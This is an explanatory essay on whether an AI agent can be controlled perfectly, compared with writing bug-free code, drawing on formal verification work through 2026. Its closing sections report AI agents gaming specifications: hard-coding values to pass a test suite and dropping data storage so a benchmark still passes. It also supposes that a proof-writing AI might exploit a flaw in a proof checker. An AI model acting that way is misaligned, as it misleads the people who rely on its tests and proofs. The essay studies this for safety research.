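# Bug-free code and the perfect control of complex agents

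## What is the argument that compares controlling an agent with writing bug-free code?

Large computer programs contain errors, and since the 2010s some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have argued that an AI system that plans and acts on its own is harder to get right than any ordinary program. They conclude that if nobody can write a large ordinary program without errors, nobody will make the AI system do exactly what people want in every situation. In 1985 a software engineer made a closely related case against a missile shield. Much of the disagreement is about what people mean by "error", "control" and, above all, "perfect".

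### One small program

A program is a set of instructions for a computer. Binary search, which computer science students learn early, is a program for finding a value in a sorted list. It checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats on what is left, as a person might when looking up a name in a printed directory. The program stores the ends of the remaining section as two numbers, *low* and *high*, and computes the middle as (low + high) / 2. The version in the standard library of the Java programming language was 17 lines long.

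A specification states what a system must and must not do. A specification for binary search might require that, given a sorted list and a value, the program return a position where the value appears, or a negative number if the value is absent. A bug is a case in which a system departs from its specification. Joshua Bloch, in *Extra, Extra* (2006), traced a bug in this program to the line that computes the middle. An ordinary whole number in Java cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, and a sum over that limit wraps round to a negative number. If the program searches a list of 1.5 billion entries for a value in the upper half, then after one step *low* is 750,000,000 and *high* is 1,499,999,999. Their sum is 2,249,999,999, which the computer stores as −2,044,967,297. Half of that is a position about a billion places before the start of the list, so the program crashes.

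Bloch wrote the Java version of binary search himself, and the bug was in it for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. The same bug had been in the textbook *Programming Pearls* for two decades, even though the book's author, Jon Bentley, had tested his binary search and proved it correct.

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. One failing input shows that a program is wrong, but showing that it is right takes an argument, as a quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM illustrates. Formal verification supplies that argument as a mathematical proof covering every input the stated assumptions allow. Everything the proof takes for granted, including the model of the hardware and the specification itself, makes up its trusted base. Bentley's proof assumed a computer that could store integers of any size, so it treated the faulty line as taking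 the average of two numbers, although a real machine can get the wrong result when the numbers are large.

A program can also go wrong because its specification is wrong. Suppose a shop keeps its orders sorted by customer and wants to look up each customer's earliest order. Binary search returns whichever match it hits first, perhaps the fourth order of nine. The code meets its specification, which asked only for a position where the value appears, so this is a specification error rather than a bug. Validation, which checks whether the specification describes what people want, would catch it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants, distinguishes verification from validation in its glossary with the questions "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?"

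The argument concerns software of another sort. In a learned system, such as the neural network behind a chatbot, the behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data and not from instructions that a person wrote, so there may be no faulty line to find. An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a task and sees their results. An example would be a program which, told to deal with a refund request, reads the customer's emails, looks up the order and sends the money. Behavioural control of an agent means making its actions meet a stated requirement in every situation it encounters. (The Singapore AI Safety Institute uses "control" more narrowly, for monitoring a finished system and stepping in when needed.)

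### The argument in steps

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Perfect control of an agent requires an exact specification of the behaviour people want, and a system that never departs from it.
2. No software of any size has met either condition.
3. An agent is more complex than that software.
4. If people have failed at the simpler task, they will fail at the more complex one.
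5. So nobody will achieve perfect control of an agent.

The requirement of an exact specification in step 1 is a claim of principle and close to a definition. If the specification is wrong somewhere, or the agent departs from it, the agent will do something nobody wanted. The claim is not quite a truism, because people get what they want from a good plumber without an exact specification of plumbing, and a learned system might pick up from examples a requirement that nobody managed to write down. But without an exact specification, nobody could check that the system had got everything right. A program, too, can be free of bugs without anyone knowing it. Bloch wrote that programmers strongly suspect his repaired binary search has no bugs but do not know it. He had reason for caution, because a reader later pointed out that his first repair for the C language relied on behaviour that the language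 standard does not guarantee. The requirement is therefore much more secure as a claim about perfection that people can confirm than as a claim about perfection itself.

The claim about software's record is empirical, so new work can overturn it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has pressed the comparison more than anyone, relies heavily on this record. Yampolskiy (2021) wrote that much can be inferred about future AI from the "abysmal safety and security of modern software", and pointed to the licence agreements in which developers disclaim all responsibility for what their products do. That evidence is weaker than it looks. Licence terms show which liabilities a company will accept, which is a legal decision. And as Yampolskiy noted in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), developers release most software without attempting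 formal verification, so the record is limited evidence of what they could achieve if they tried. The minority of projects that did aim at verified software provide fairer evidence.

The claim that agents are "more complex" is also empirical, but complexity can mean several things. Size alone cannot be what matters, since a bug remained in a 17-line program for years. Yampolskiy also grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable". The argument therefore requires agents to be more complex in ways that lead to errors. He named one in a June 2024 interview, which appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. He said that testers of a narrow, deterministic system know the edge cases and what the right answers look like, whereas a general system has an infinite range of possible tests and nobody knows what to test for.

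The argument also infers future failure from past failure, a step that people who use it tend not to state. This induction can make success look unlikely, but it can't show that success is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, distinguished two uses of "impossible" in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. One refers to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and the other means "I can't see any way to do that". In his 2022 paper, Yampolskiy aims for a proof. The record of software can support only the second, weaker kind of claim, so some pessimists add theorems about undecidable questions, which no single algorithm can answer correctly for every program.

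### Where the comparison came from

An older, related argument concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. David Parnas had researched software engineering for more than 20 years, including over eight on real-time software for military aircraft, when he resigned from an SDI panel. He submitted the essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) with his resignation, and he insisted that his conclusions rested on that research and not on politics. The abstract of Parnas's *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986) says the central reason for distrust was that nobody could verify the software by actual use. Even if the program were correct, nobody could know this without a realistic test, and the only realistic test was a nuclear attack.

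If use cannot settle the matter, a proof might. Luke Muehlhauser considered that possibility in 2013, when he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. His essay *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* takes its examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor a very large number, and people called the scheme "provably secure". But the essay's examples show three weaknesses in such proofs. First, nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Second, the formal requirements left out things an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon observed that breaking the scheme is much easier for an attacker who can trick the user into decrypting a message the attacker chose, and others have broken systems by measuring a computer's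 power consumption. Third, a proof can be wrong. A team published a digital signature scheme with a security proof in 2007, and another team broke it two years later. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed.

Muehlhauser concluded that no system can be provably safe in the strongest sense, because nobody can be fully certain that the specification captures everything people care about or that the proof contains no mistakes. He still thought proofs were worth having because they give more precision than any other method. He expected an advanced AI built without them to fail.

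Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, address only one of Muehlhauser's two doubts. They are good at catching the kind of error that broke the signature scheme, but they don't resolve his doubt about the specification. The essay quotes Yudkowsky's 2005 point that, if the logical system is consistent, a checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. This counts against Yampolskiy's claim in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that a large enough proof about a complex enough environment is much less likely to be free of bugs. Length is a serious worry when people read the proof, but when a machine checks it, the worry shifts to the trusted base. Yampolskiy is right that the checker is itself a program that somebody has to trust.

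The comparison in its present form owes much to a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Learning to get things right first time* (2015), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, posting as owencb, observed that people solve most problems by trial and error, but that they might have to give an AI good values without it. He proposed that programmers practise by writing or editing code that had to be free of bugs, without running any of it before they submitted it. Companies might pay for the training, or teams might compete for cash prizes. He saw "some parallels between value specification and programming", and thought the habits might carry over.

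The replies raised most of the points of the later debate. A commenter called Shmi, with long experience in the industry, answered that nobody can write bug-free code of any complexity, usually because people cannot produce bug-free formal requirements. In the vocabulary above, that is a point about specification errors, and it would hold even if every program met its specification. John_Maxwell was more hopeful. He quoted the developer of the mail program qmail, who had offered $500 in 1997 for a security hole in it. Years later, with qmail running on more than a million servers, the developer reported that nobody had tried to claim the money, though he admitted to several bugs of other kinds. Maxwell also wondered whether one could treat almost every failure of an advanced AI as a subtle bug, where the machine does what its makers said rather than what they meant. Computer scientists might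 find that framing easier to accept. Cotton-Barratt liked the idea but worried that it would bring misconceptions of its own.

Gram_Stone thought the parallel failed. Formal verification would deal with most bugs in the classical sense, but making the specification refer to the whole of human values was the hard part, a philosophical and scientific problem that good programming practice could not solve. Another commenter, gjm, replied that the post had proposed training in getting things right first time, not suggested that bug-hunting techniques would make AI safe, but he allowed that practice at one task may not help much with the other if the two are unlike. Cotton-Barratt conceded "important disanalogies". He had picked software largely for convenience, because it is easy to set new and difficult programming problems and to tell whether somebody has solved them.

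Controlling an agent differs from writing code for a programming contest, where the problem comes with a specification that a judge can use to score the code. Nobody has such a specification for an agent that has to serve human values.

Two other commenters rejected the premise that everything depends on care in advance. jacob_cannell argued that engineers turn one-shot problems into repeated ones by building simulations, and gave the example of missile defence, which Parnas had thought hopeless. bortels, who worked in computer security, said that complex things will fail and that the trick is to design them so that they still work when they do. Cotton-Barratt accepted simulation as one more way of getting things right first time. He doubted that training would ever reach total reliability, but guessed that programmers might halve their bug rate by working at a twentieth of normal speed,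 and thought that could be worth doing. He had proposed the comparison to recommend practice, and it was others who concluded that perfect control is out of reach.

### Yampolskiy's version

Yampolskiy draws that conclusion without reservation. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at everything, amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine". Its makers would have to create "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs" and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. He argued that more effort might raise assurance to 99.9 per cent and then slightly higher, but never to 100, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will hit whatever flaws remain.

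A century at that pace comes to about *N* = 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions. If each one fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so *p* has to be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for even odds of a century without failure. No feasible amount of testing could establish a failure rate that low. But the calculation assumes that failures happen at random, and many bugs don't work that way. A correct repair to binary search, for example, prevents overflow on every call, as long as the assumptions of its proof hold. The calculation is more relevant where failures do resemble random draws from an enormous pool of situations, as they may when the public uses a learned system.

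Yampolskiy's other point is that the software keeps changing. People can verify fixed code, he said in the interview, but they have a much harder time once a system keeps learning and rewriting itself. *Designing for perpetual control* opens with another of his remarks from 2024, which compares the promise that every new version will be as safe as the last to a perpetual motion device. The essay extends the thought to any machine that never stops learning. If only a tiny fraction of the changes it could make are safe, then given enough time it will surely make an unsafe one. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that so few changes are safe. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has shown that a comparable law governs safety. One reader of the essay replied that humanity is a perpetual learning machine as well, so the same reasoning would apply to people governing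 themselves.

The meaning of "control" varies between arguments. Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it uses a model of the passenger to infer that they probably need a restroom, and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, nobody gives an order, and the car stops at a gym because the system predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout. He dismisses a fifth, hybrid kind, in which person and machine merge, arguing that the human brain would become a bottleneck.

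The four kinds of control amount to four specifications. The car's behaviour must match the words of the order, the words plus ordinary caution, the wish behind the words, or the passenger's own good. Each specification is harder to write down than the one before it and gives the passenger less say. Yampolskiy argues that none of them can deliver both safety and control with complete certainty. He argues against explicit control with a paradox in which a machine ordered to "Disobey!" fails to follow the order whether it complies or refuses. The paradox shows only that no agent can obey every conceivable order, including contradictory ones. An agent might still be able to meet a consistent specification. Similarly, no program can print a number that is both odd and even, but this isn't considered a failure of software engineering. Yampolskiy's point about delegated control is stronger, because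 people no longer control a machine that decides everything for their benefit, whether or not it is safe.

### Four meanings of "perfect"

Both sides of the argument switch between four standards, often within a single paragraph. The table applies each standard to the shop's binary search and to an agent that handles the shop's refunds.

| What "perfect" means | For binary search | For a refund agent |
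|---|---|---|
| No departure from the written specification | It returns a valid position for every sorted list the machine can hold | It never breaks a written rule, such as a limit on payments |
| A specification that captures the intention | The specification asks for the earliest order, if that is what the shop wants | The rules allow exactly the refunds the shop would want to pay |
| A failure rate below a stated bound | Fewer than one wrong answer in a billion searches | Fewer than one wrong refund in a million |
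| No irreversible harm | The shop can correct any wrong answer | The shop can recover any wrong payment |

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A binary search that meets its specification in every case can still return the wrong order to the shop. One agent might make a mistake every day that the shop can always undo, while another might make one mistake in ten years that empties the company's account.

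Shmi and Gram_Stone discussed whether a specification can capture the intention. Yampolskiy's "zero bugs" requires that the system never depart from its specification, while bortels wanted designs that survive their own failures. The numbered argument requires both an exact specification and perfect adherence to it, so even if every step is sound, it establishes nothing about bounded failure rates or avoiding irreversible harm. A shop's agent can have a bounded failure rate and avoid irreversible harm while still being full of bugs.

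Yampolskiy adds a further premise to complete the argument. He writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where the possible impact is existential, and he told the podcast that someone whose account is hacked can get a new credit card, but nobody can issue a new humanity. On that view, any failure might be the irreversible one, and a low failure rate only delays it. The premise concerns how much an agent can affect and whether people would get a second attempt, and evidence about the number of bugs in software is not relevant to either.

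## How close has software come to being free of bugs?

Until recently, few teams tried to remove every bug from a program because the work cost so much. That changed in 2026, when AI models began to write more formal proofs than any team of people could.

### Care without proof

The US space shuttle's flight software is the usual example of how far careful work alone can reduce bugs. Charles Fishman described the team behind it in the *Fast Company* article *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996). The last three versions of the program, each about 420,000 lines long, had one error each, and the last eleven had 17 in total. Fishman estimated that commercial programs of similar complexity would have 5,000 errors. The team had 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year, or about $83 a year per line. Before changing the code, the team wrote down exactly what the change should do. One change, which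 let the shuttle navigate by satellite, affected 6,366 lines and had a 2,500-page specification.

These figures include only the errors that people found. The shuttle's first launch, in 1981, was delayed two days by a timing fault between its main and backup computers that had gone undetected through years of testing. One error per version is close to none, but even excellent testers had no way to show that a version had no errors.

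### Where the bugs in verified systems were

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides what every other program may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof about its C code: whatever the code does, an abstract specification of the kernel permits. It follows that the code never crashes, and never overflows a buffer by writing past the end of the memory it has reserved. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines. The team spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof, though nine of those went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. While matching the C code to the design, they found 160 bugs, and earlier testing and use had caught only 16 of them.

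Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, draws similar ratios from the team's later retrospective, with proving taking about ten times as long as design and coding. He blames that overhead for keeping the languages of proof assistants "extremely niche". He recalls spending whole days proving quite simple things, sometimes only to discover that the statement was false.

The seL4 proof of 2009 assumed that the hardware, some 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the C compiler all worked correctly. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and compilers have bugs of their own. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the resulting programs' outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. They reported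 in 2011 that Csmith had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

One of those compilers was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues had verified with the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major successes in verifying software on a large scale. Csmith found six mistranslations in CompCert's front end, the part that first reads the C code, which Leroy had not yet verified. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, but the next program in the chain caught them. The verified middle of CompCert had none of the bugs that Csmith found in the middle of every other compiler. By early 2011, testing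 that used about six years of processor time had found no mistranslations in CompCert's development version.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found much the same in 2017, when they examined three verified distributed systems, programs that keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven of the 16 bugs they found were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the outside world, for example by writing to disk or unpacking network messages. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The team searched for more than eight months and found no errors in the verified protocols, despite looking specifically for them.

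A more recent attack on verified code had a similar result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, did much of the work. The test ran the program 105 million times on inputs meant to break it, and the program's own code never overflowed a buffer or read outside an array. The test did find two bugs, both in parts that the proofs did not cover. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code on which every compiled Lean program depends.

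A server crash is just as bad for the user whether the bug was in verified or unverified code. Still, these cases are evidence against the claim that any large program is bound to have bugs everywhere. People searched hard for bugs in the verified parts, using tools that found plenty elsewhere, and found almost none.

### Can searchers find every flaw?

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox web browser, has suggested that defenders might make software free of bugs by searching for them instead of proving that the code has none. Its announcement, quoted in the blog post *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, describes two rounds of work with Anthropic in early 2026. The first used the model Claude Opus 4.6 and led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. The second used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic gave only to selected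 organisations, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* pointed out that the official advisory for Firefox 150 listed more than 40 numbered vulnerabilities and credited only three to Claude, so many of the 271 were probably less severe. But the advisory's count can understate the number of bugs, since Mozilla often groups many memory errors under a single number.

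In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and expects that defenders can "finally find them all". Any program of finite length has finitely many faulty lines, so the claim is interesting only if the number is small enough to work through. Mozilla thought it was small enough because people had built Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it, which limits how obscure its bugs can be (a trained neural network has no such modules). Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the 271. If so, Mythos was finding familiar kinds of bugs faster, rather than finding a new and possibly endless supply.

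The bug counts so far do not show that Firefox is running out of bugs. A stronger model found twelve times as many as its predecessor had, so the first search had missed most of them. Holley's claim would be much more plausible if a far stronger model searched the same code and found almost nothing. Even then, changes to Firefox would introduce new bugs.

Maintainers also have to fix the bugs that searches find. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 projects, and it knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight. Some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without telling Anthropic, and some reports were recent. But many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who can't work through a backlog as Mozilla's paid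 engineers did. For such a project, a better search at first lengthens the list of known bugs in software that people are still running.

### Turning tests into theorems

Searching for bugs also can't show when none are left. A proof can show this for the property it covers, but until recently people had to write most proofs by hand. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes how far manual proof got with the standard library of the programming language Rust, which has tens of thousands of functions. In the first year, contributors wrote 725 set-ups for one checking tool and more than 50 proofs for another. Growth levelled off around October 2025, with only a small fraction of the library covered. A tool that generates the set-ups automatically raised their number about tenfold, so not all of the recent progress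 is due to language models.

The largest advance came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which people had already written for these libraries. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of random or mutated inputs and watches for crashes. Google runs such tests for more than a thousand open-source projects through a service called OSS-Fuzz. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what happened to 239 of these entry points. The procedure went roughly like this:

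1. Take an existing fuzz test, which checks whether the program survives one particular input, and restate it as a theorem about all inputs. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.
2. Compile the test and the library into instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor with a fairly simple instruction set, and state the theorem about those instructions instead of the source code.
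3. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq. The proof has to follow the effect of the instructions on memory, and show for each loop that some condition, such as "the position is still inside the buffer", holds however often the loop repeats.
4. If the proof gets stuck because the theorem is false, there is a bug. Claude patches the code and resumes the proof on the new version.
5. Have Rocq's own checker go through the finished proof.

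The theorem covers inputs under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never try more than a trivial share of them.

A proof must account for bugs that random testing would almost never trigger. Suppose somebody hides a crash that happens only when eight consecutive bytes of the input have one particular value. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a tester trying a million a second would need some 585,000 years to go through them all. Real fuzzers improve on this by observing which branches a program takes and keeping the inputs that reach new code, but if the program compares all eight bytes at once, the simpler fuzzers can't detect a partial match. Whoever writes a proof has to show that no input reaches the branch that crashes, which is impossible here because some input does. Claude found real bugs that had gone unnoticed for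 years.

The whole project took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes the result, which averages about 750,000 lines for each entry point. The researcher Alperen Keles puts the total at a billion lines. At the seL4 team's pace of roughly 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's productivity, because proofs about machine code are long and repetitive and nobody asked Claude to be brief. But even if nine lines in ten were unnecessary, the rest would be far more than any human team has written.

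The property is much weaker than the one the seL4 team proved. A library that returns the wrong answer without crashing satisfies the theorem, unless the fuzz test contains an assertion that catches the mistake. The theorem applies only to code that runs from the chosen entry points, in one thread, with a fixed memory budget, on a model of RISC-V and Linux. Anthropic also published specifications for some targets that Claude had not managed to prove, so the 239 include only the successful attempts.

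The limit on input size can also matter. The overflow in Java's binary search occurs only in lists of more than about a billion entries, and a 64 MB input has room for only about 64 million, even at one byte each. If a program read its list from such an input, the theorem would be true of it even with the bug. Jon Bentley's proof had the same gap, but his assumption was implicit, whereas the limit here is written in the theorem.

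### What a proof takes on trust

A large advantage of working on compiled code is that the compiler no longer belongs to the trusted base. If the compiler mistranslates the program in a way that matters, the proof will fail, because it is about the compiled version. But compiled code is more complicated to reason about, and the libraries in the project ran in a simpler setting than most users have. Anthropic acknowledged that the proofs cover RISC-V processors and a C library called musl, while most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to glibc, the larger C library usually used on Linux.

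The security firm Zellic set out to close that gap. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents what the firm believes to be the first published proof covering a complete run of an x86 program with glibc, from when Linux starts it to when it exits. Such a proof is much harder for glibc on x86 than for musl on RISC-V. Leip reports that before the program's own code begins, glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl. A routine that compares two strings takes 14 instructions in musl and 316, including 45 jumps, in the version of glibc that Zellic had to deal with.

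Zellic began work in mid-September 2026 and published at the end of October. Its theorem has a long list of conditions. The processor has to match the one in the developers' test machine, the program's requests to Linux for memory have to succeed, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The theorem also doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's main part begins. That is reasonable for a research preview, but someone who heard only that Zellic had "verified the program" would probably not expect it.

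Two weeks later Google's AI laboratory applied similar methods to security, which users care about more directly. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, at the level of machine instructions for ARM processors. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. People still have to trust the specifications and the model of the processor, which total about 26,000 lines.

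The proof has 250 lines for every trusted line, so anyone who wants to check the result has far less to read. But the 26,000 trusted lines are still about three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel in C, and an error in them could mean that the theorem holds for something other than Signal on a real phone. An AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, so people have to read them with some suspicion. Effort spent on the processor model is more useful, because the next project can reuse the model once enough people have checked it.

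The trusted base also includes the proof checker. The designers of proof assistants try to concentrate that trust in one small program that checks the proofs, called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes a serious bug found in Lean's kernel in July 2026. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled an unusual kind of data definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of the statement "False". In standard logic anything follows from a falsehood, so that proof could have been used to "prove" any program free of bugs. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

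The obvious precaution is to run every proof through a second checker written by someone else. An independent checker called nanoda would have caught this proof, because it did not have the same bug. But according to the release notes from Lean (2026), Kumar had also built a proof that exploited both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. For another kernel bug, Lean reports that nanoda accepted the bogus proof too. If two checkers each missed one bad proof in a thousand, independently of each other, both would miss only one in a million, but that calculation doesn't hold when someone is looking for a proof that both will accept.

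Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit a bug like Lean's by accident, and the release notes describe a malicious program deceiving the kernel. That was mostly reassuring when people wrote the proofs, but an AI system that gets credit whenever the checker accepts its work might find a flaw in the checker before it finds a real proof. The Lean bug doesn't affect the Anthropic and Theorem proofs, because they were checked in Rocq, which has a separate kernel. It is still a reason to publish proofs so that other people can check them with other tools. Anthropic has released part of its material and invited others to check it.

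Keles (2026) makes a broader complaint in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, although he describes himself as very optimistic about the technique. He is fairly confident that a reported bug exists, because a person can read and reproduce the report, but he has no such confidence in announcements of verified systems. A proof covers every case, so a mistake in any definition behind it can invalidate the whole claim. He welcomes proofs about compiled code because they shrink the trusted base, but thinks the rest is still huge, since it includes the behaviour of both the processor and Linux.

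Keles also worries that AI is producing more "formally verified software" than the reviewers in a small field can examine. He guesses that it has multiplied the amount by perhaps a thousand. People used to take "verified" on trust for seL4 and CompCert because the proofs had taken years, and the researchers would have ruined their reputations by proving something trivial. Other experts reviewed those proofs and built on them, and the systems still had bugs. Keles proposes that people stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties that have been verified.

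The objection seems right, but it does little to weaken the case for proof. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both stated the limits of their results, as Keles acknowledges. The objection applies more to people who repeat the headline and to projects that no outsider has examined.

### The kind of bug-free code that exists

How much a proof can cover depends on the kind of program. Cryptography is close to ideal because a cipher has an exact mathematical definition, so a proof can rule out wrong answers as well as crashes. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library of code written entirely by AI models, has a proof for each algorithm that the machine code computes what the definition requires. A second proof shows that the running time does not depend on the secret data, so an attacker can't learn a key by timing the program. The library covers six processor types.

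Python is at the other extreme. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy the main Python interpreter into Lean, function by function, and prove theorems about the copies. Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, and in practice this interpreter's behaviour defines the language. By November 2026 the agents had covered 16 per cent of the interpreter, with 4,071 functions accepted, and had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of those concern faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The theorems are about the copies, and the only evidence that each copy matches the original is testing on tens of thousands of inputs. Where the manual doesn't cover some odd behaviour, someone still has to decide whether it is a bug.

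A claim that code is free of bugs can therefore be true and checkable, provided it specifies a property, a program and the assumptions. An example is "This compiled program, on a RISC-V machine that behaves like the model, will not crash on any input under 64 MB", and by late 2026 there were proofs of this for entry points in 123 libraries in everyday use. The pessimists' premise that no software of any size has ever met an exact specification is false. They can still make the narrower claim that no large program has an exact specification of everything its users want from it. AI-written proofs have weakened that claim much less, because a proof starts from a specification that somebody has already chosen.

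## Can the behaviour we want be written down exactly?

A proof assistant confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but a theorem can pass that check without stating what anyone intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark, in which someone reasons that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. An AI model that translates mathematics into Lean turned this mistake into a theorem with a valid proof. It declared *x* to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion follows from an impossible assumption.

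Mistakes like this are harder to spot in software, where a specification can involve dozens of choices. Tolmach and Klaus mention a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations count as a single step. If they choose badly, the proof will still be valid, but it will show that the queue meets the wrong specification.

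### A compressor that compresses nothing

The verified version of zlib that survived 105 million test runs is called lean-zip. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, prints its main theorem. In ordinary notation, for every string of bytes *d* shorter than 2³⁰ (about a gigabyte) and every compression level *k*,

decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = *d*.

The theorem guarantees that anyone who compresses a file and then decompresses it gets the original back, which is probably what users care about most. But it is also true of a pair of programs that both return their input unchanged, and so never make a file smaller.

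Because lean-zip has to produce files in the standard zlib format, it can't return the input as it is, but the format still allows it to store the data uncompressed, in blocks of up to 65,535 bytes with a five-byte header each. The file's own header and checksum take another six bytes, so a million-byte file would come out 86 bytes longer. Ordinary zlib offers this as compression level 0.

The real lean-zip does compress data, and it passed zlib's existing tests before Claude proved any theorems about it. In his slides, de Moura writes above this theorem that the AI "proved the code correct", but "correct" here means only that decompressing the compressed data returns the original.

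Requiring the output always to be shorter than the input would not repair the specification, because no program can meet that requirement. There are 256ⁿ possible files of *n* bytes but only (256ⁿ − 1)/255 shorter ones, and two files that compress to the same output can't both be recovered. At most one file in 255 of any given length can shrink by even a byte, and at most about one in 10²⁴ can shrink by ten. Compressors are useful because the files people keep are very unusual ones, full of repeated words and patches of blue sky. A sensible size requirement therefore has to refer to the files people keep, which have no mathematical definition.

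Engineers usually judge a compression program by a fixed collection of test files, and might require it to reduce the collection to 40 per cent of its size. A program could then carry its own copies of the test files, replace each one with a short code number, and put an extra byte in front of every other file to mark it as unchanged. It would meet the size requirement and satisfy the round-trip theorem, but it would be useless. Meeting a stated requirement in a way that defeats its purpose is called specification gaming, and AI agents already do it. De Moura reports that a C compiler written by Anthropic's agents has values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the result still passed every test.

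If the specification also has a time limit, a proof can count the program's steps, but how many seconds they take depends on the machine. A time limit also doesn't settle how to trade speed against size. ImperialViolet (2026) plots this trade-off for four compressors on 64 MiB of Lean source code, and attributes the growing popularity of one of them, Zstandard, largely to its decompression speed. Somebody archiving old records might prefer the smallest file, however slow it is to open. Lorica explains that as AI agents modified lean-zip's code, Lean rechecked the proof after each change, while separate benchmarks measured speed. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a version written in Rust, but it used more memory.

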